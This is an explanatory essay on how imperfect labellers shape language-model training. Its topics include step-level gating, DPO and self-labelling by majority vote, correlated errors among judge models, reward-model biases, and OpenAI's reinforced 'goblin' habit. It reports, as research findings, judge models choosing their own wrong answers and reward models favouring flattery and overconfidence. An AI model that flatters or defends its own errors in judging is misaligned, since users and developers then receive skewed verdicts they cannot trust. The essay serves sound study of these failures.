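If the starting chance is 0.8, the threshold is 0.56. Steps that leave the chance clearly above the threshold are labeled "accept", and the first step that takes it clearly below is labeled "reject". Later steps get no label, because they may be sound reasoning built on the rejected step.

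The gate is the same language model with a small set of additional trainable weights, which are active only during scoring. It reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, followed by a special marker. The acceptance score compares the logits of the tokens "+" and "−" at the marker:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = \ell^{+} - \ell^{-}$$

Training teaches the gate to predict the labels. It also uses pairs of steps that continue the same text, one good and one bad, with the loss

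$$\log\bigl(1 + \exp(z_{\text{bad}} - z_{\text{good}})\bigr)$$

The loss comes from RankNet, a 2005 method for learning to rank, and has the same form as the CRINGE loss. Without paired examples, the gate could do well just by learning which problems are hard. The bad steps are the model's own mistakes, but training only lowers the gate's acceptance scores for them. It doesn't change the weights that generate the solutions, so the model remains just as likely to produce a bad step on its first try.

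A second phase, *policy refinement*, trains the gate on final answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem while the gate samples whether to accept or reject each step, with probabilities based on its scores. Every decision in a solution gets that solution's advantage, computed as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

When the finished system answers a problem, it accepts any step that scores above a fixed threshold. It tries at most eight versions of a step and rejects at most 12 versions in a whole solution. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of competition mathematics problems, and the brackets give the number of generated tokens relative to a single pass.

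| | Single pass | Random rejection | Trained gate | Majority of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 (1) | 54.5 (1.14) | 64.6 (1.21) | 62.4 (8.11) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1 (1) | 20.9 (1.26) | 30.5 (1.40) | 30.2 (8.06) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7 (1) | 60.3 (1.14) | 66.8 (1.28) | 70.6 (7.34) |

The gate raised accuracy by 5.4 to 10.1 points and used 21 to 40 percent more tokens. For two of the three models, it did at least as well as a majority vote that used about six times as many tokens. Qwen3-14B reached 60.0 percent with the gate but without policy refinement, which added the other 4.6 of its 10.1 points. When Xiong and colleagues also labelled the steps after the first crossing as bad, accuracy was only 57.1 percent and token use rose to 1.62 times that of a single pass. This fits Hwang and colleagues' earlier finding that penalising the steps after an error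 does harm.

The extra running time was small. One evaluation with Qwen3-14B took 1.26 hours with the gate, compared with 1.09 hours for a single pass and 8.81 hours for eight answers per problem. But training each model took about 200 hours on a server with H200 GPUs, so the method saves computation only if the model then answers many problems.

The size of the gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. Xiong and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs, but every single-pass score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, which would be very unlikely for such averages. The baseline may therefore come from one run. On the two sets of 100 problems, the scores for random rejection are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so that comparison may have used only 30 problems from each set. A gain of 10 points is still probably too large to be chance, but the 5.4-point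 gain for the Llama model is less certain.

The gate also judges long stretches of text. A typical solution had about nine steps, and the gain disappeared when Xiong and colleagues limited steps to 256 or 512 tokens. The gate therefore learns that a page or more of reasoning has made success less likely, but not which line is wrong. Its training labels come from checked final answers, which give it information the model did not have when it wrote the step, so the gate may not share all of that model's errors even though it is built from the same model.

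## Mistakes that the labeller does not see

The gate in the last experiment learned from final answers that a program had checked against known results. Many tasks have no such check, and all the methods so far act directly only on the mistakes that their labeller catches. Penalising observed bad behaviour can leave the same behaviour in place in cases that the penalty doesn't reach, either because the model never makes the mistake during training or because the labeller accepts it.

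### Mistakes that never come up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, describe the first case for DPO. They rewrite the loss for one pair as

$$-\log \frac{\pi(y_w)^\beta}{\pi(y_w)^\beta + R^\beta\,\pi(y_l)^\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The loss falls to zero when the probability of the rejected answer $y_l$ falls to zero, whatever happens to the other answers. Suppose a fixed dataset pairs the correct price of the painting, 482000, with the wrong price 484000, and the model often writes a third answer, 486000, that is not in any pair. Training can reduce the probability of 484000 to zero and still leave 486000 with a probability of 0.9, so the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.1.

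Sampling from the current model shows the labeller most common mistakes, because an answer with a probability of 0.9 soon turns up. It is much less useful for rare mistakes, since eight samples have less than a 1 percent chance of including an answer with a probability of 0.001. Prompts outside the training set get no samples. Shared parameters can help, since penalising one wrong sum may make similar errors less likely on other prompts. They can also do harm, as when training on pairs of refusals made two models refuse less.

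### Mistakes that pass

In the second case, the model makes the mistake but the labeller accepts it. Earlier examples were bad steps in solutions with a correct final answer, and programs that passed two tests but would have failed a third.

Suppose a model writes 100 outputs. Sixty are right, 30 have mistakes that the labeller catches, and 10 have mistakes that the labeller misses. Training then eliminates the 30 caught mistakes and spreads their share over the right outputs and the missed mistakes, in proportion to how common each was.

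| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 85.7% |
| Wrong and rejected | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong but passed | 10% | 14.3% |
| Error that the labeller measures | 30% | 0% |
| Actual error | 40% | 14.3% |

Training has reduced actual error by almost 26 points. But unseen error has grown by more than four points, which the measured error rate of zero does not reflect. A user who had always discarded the outputs that the labeller rejects would gain no accuracy, because 10 of the 70 passing outputs were wrong before training, the same 14.3 percent error rate as after it.

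The proportional split follows from the known solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this solution to rewards of 1 and 0. It multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Right outputs and unseen mistakes get the same factor, so their ratio stays at six to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, right outputs end at 81.0 percent, unseen mistakes at 13.5 percent and rejected outputs at 5.5 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected share falls almost to zero.

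A short training run can depart from these proportions because a penalty shifts probability mainly to whichever remaining answer is already most likely. Suppose the three groups are single answers to one prompt, and training takes one full step to lower the probability of the rejected answer. The right answer rises from 60 to 67.5 percent, and the unseen mistake falls from 10 to 9.7 percent. If the two starting probabilities are swapped, the mistake rises to 67.5 percent and the right answer falls to 9.7 percent. Unseen mistakes are therefore most likely to gain probability on prompts where they are already the model's usual answer.

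### Models that label their own answers

Having a model label its own output is a severe test of this argument, because the labeller has the same misconceptions as the writer. One common method uses a majority vote. The model answers a problem many times, the most frequent final answer counts as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that reaches that answer.

In the painting example, the model reaches \$480,000 and then writes 484000 with probability 0.5, the correct 482000 with probability 0.4, and another wrong sum with probability 0.1. With enough samples, 484000 wins the vote, so the correct answer becomes a negative example. If each round of training reaches its optimum with $\beta = 1$, the probability of 484000 rises to 0.73 after one round and 0.88 after two, while the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.22 and then 0.10. He and colleagues prove that the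 process converges on the first majority answer if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the model did at least as well as one trained with the answer key. Later, its agreement with its own votes kept rising while its accuracy on test problems fell. Changing the settings delayed the decline, but even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

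To study single problems, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with its own confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Self-labelling can still help. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. They attribute this to training making the model more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where it already leans towards the right answer. Training on small datasets also avoided collapse.

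The wrong labels do seem to cause the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to find the problems where the majority vote was wrong and removed only those from training. Accuracy then stayed stable. With the wrong labels included, the votes became less accurate over time, so the model trained on worse labels each round.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why habits are especially likely to grow. A parameter that affects all answers in the same way, for example by favouring one format or number, receives the majority-vote signal from every problem at once, while a parameter that matters for one problem receives only that problem's share. Self-labelling therefore amplifies what a model does across many prompts, including its characteristic mistakes. The same work finds that initially confident models never collapse,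 even in much longer training, but such models can be confident in wrong answers.

### Passing a wrong answer and failing a right one

A majority vote can make both kinds of labelling error at once. In the painting example, the vote passes 484000 and fails 482000, so nine answers in ten get the wrong reward. Only the third answer, which is wrong and fails, gets the right reward.

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether passing a wrong answer does more harm than failing a right one. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with correct rewards, and then flipped some of the rewards. For the same total number of errors, the model did worse when more of them were wrong answers that passed. Those errors reward the mistake itself, whereas failing a right answer weakens the push in the right direction.

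Incomplete code tests, by contrast, did little harm in an experiment described earlier. One difference is that those tests stayed fixed, whereas a model's votes change as it trains. Tan and colleagues found that tying the reward to the model's confidence helped when its majority answer was right and hurt when that answer was wrong.

### Self-labelling without right answers

Open-ended requests have no final answer to vote on, so Chen and colleagues ranked answers by the score implicit in the DPO loss, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. After a first round of DPO on the UltraFeedback preference data, this score tends to be high for answers that the training favoured. In each later round, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

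The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also had the models grade their own answers from a written prompt.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO score | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, written grading | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, DPO score | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, written grading | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |

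The DPO score worked well for two rounds, but most of the gain disappeared in the third. Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed, so growing labelling errors are not the only possible cause.

This labeller's bias towards long answers was easy to measure. Without a correction, the answers it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. Subtracting a small penalty for each character from the labelling score removed the difference and raised Zephyr's first-round score from 13.3 to 18.9, in a version that used only the model's own labels. Researchers could make this correction because they already knew that preference training tends to favour long answers.

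### Judges that prefer their own text

A judge model that compares its own answer with another model's usually prefers its own, possibly because its own is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers to separate bias from good judgement. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and each comparison ran twice with the order of the answers swapped.

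When strong models preferred their own answers, they were mostly right. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97 percent of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, it did so 73 percent of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

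Both findings are consistent with a judge that checks an answer by solving the problem again. Such a judge recognises most correct answers but repeats its own misconceptions, even if it doesn't favour its own style. If it labelled preference pairs, it would mark the correct answer as the negative example in most of the cases where the model most needs correcting. The self-correction blind spot is a different problem, because it concerns errors that a model can fix when they come from a user. Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to defend a wrong answer when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

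Self-preference also varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. The models' own ratings ranged from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher, so correcting all judges by the same amount would make some of them worse.

### Errors that different models share

Using another developer's model as the judge removes the direct link between the model that writes the outputs and the model that labels them. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

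- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even on questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.
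- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what this costs a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation $\phi$, the panel is worth about

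$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

independent votes. The measured correlation of 0.391 gives 2.18 votes for nine judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 percent overall, and the best single judge scored 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a developer without an answer key would not know in advance which judge was best. The study used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct label, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

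Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the event that matters most for unseen mistakes, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, this happens at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8 percent, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2 percent. Halving both error rates to 10 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 4.2 percent. A more accurate judge can therefore help much more than a judge from a different model family.

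Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accept the same false claims about as often as two from the same family. They tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a network's internal state. The correlation was lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower (8.9 versus 9.8 percent). With a second type of probe, this rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9 versus 8.4 percent). When the researchers used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

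If one such model writes answers and another labels them, training mainly removes the mistakes that the labeller doesn't share. The labeller misses the mistakes that both models make, so these become a larger fraction of the remaining errors.

### Outside checks, mixed judges and new labels

Researchers have tried several ways to add information that the model lacks. For mathematics, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote but gives some answers more weight. A language model turns the calculations in each solution into a short program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that answer counts for several votes.

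In the painting example, suppose five of eight solutions end in 484000 and three end in the correct answer, 482000. If the program confirms those three and each counts as five votes, the correct answer wins by 15 to 5. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 48.8 percent on three tests with this method, compared with 45.9 percent with the ordinary vote. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the three, it scored 20.8 percent instead of 15.8. The improvement is modest, perhaps because running a program catches wrong arithmetic but can miss a misread question, since the program will confirm a wrong answer if the model that writes it makes the same mistake in setting up the problem.

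*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write answers and check them. The majority vote supplies labels for training the checker, which then filters the votes as it improves. This raised scores on mathematics tests by 4.7 to 5.9 percent over methods without labels, and the model's accuracy in checking its own answers rose from about 55 to more than 85 percent. The loop uses no outside information, so the gain suggests that models often have some knowledge of their errors that a simple vote does not use.

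Tan and colleagues instead pool the answers of several different models to calculate the reward, and merge the models into one after training. Although the models share errors, the result was 6.2 percent better than the best method in which a single model rewarded itself. It was still 3.6 percent worse than training with true labels.

New labels can nearly close the gap if developers choose carefully which problems to label. Wang and colleagues supplied true answers for 20 percent of the training problems and compared several ways of choosing those problems. The simplest method picked them at random and kept the model's own votes for the rest. Their own method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which votes are unreliable. CARE then requests true answers where a correction would change the rewards most, keeps the votes that look most reliable, and discards the remaining problems. The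 scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| The model's own votes | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Supplying true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because the wrong votes on the other four-fifths remained. The random choice worked better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with true answers. Part of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful labels rather than from the true answers.

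Preference labels from outside the model also helped in the experiments with the DPO score. Zephyr scored highest, 20.7, when half of the pairs in every round came from the original preference data, compared with 18.9 for its own labels alone and 13.4 for the original data alone. Llama did best with only a tenth, and the gain was smaller, from 26.9 to 27.6. However, these labels were not new, and the third-round decline occurred even when they were included.

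Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Depending on the case, this test caught 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts. It misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

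### Rewards that favour a style

These remedies mostly apply to claims and calculations that have a right answer. For style, developers often rely on reward models, which have biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that they still had biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models.

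*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared such models with people on pairs of answers that each isolated one feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked. Training on these models' preferences would reinforce those features and penalise answers without them.

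### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI found a habit of this kind in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and the company began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and the company did not consider the increases especially alarming.

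The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The instructions for Nerdy were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

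The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

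The labeller had therefore rewarded the habit itself, scoring answers with it above equally good answers without it, whereas the unseen mistakes in the worked example were only accepted along with the right answers. In a method such as GRPO, rewarding the habit would tend to make answers without it less likely.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. OpenAI concludes that the style had transferred from one setting to the other, and describes how training on model outputs can reinforce it. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention a creature, so the model learns to mention creatures more often. Some of its outputs then go into the data for later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit by imitation. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin"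 in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habitual, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the reward, which would be the most direct test. The spread could have come from shared parameters, recycled outputs or both, and OpenAI does not report how much each contributed.

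To fix this, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's output dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but goblins and gremlins appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's.

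Employees noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction is not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction does not change the model's parameters, so the habit remains. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention creatures again.
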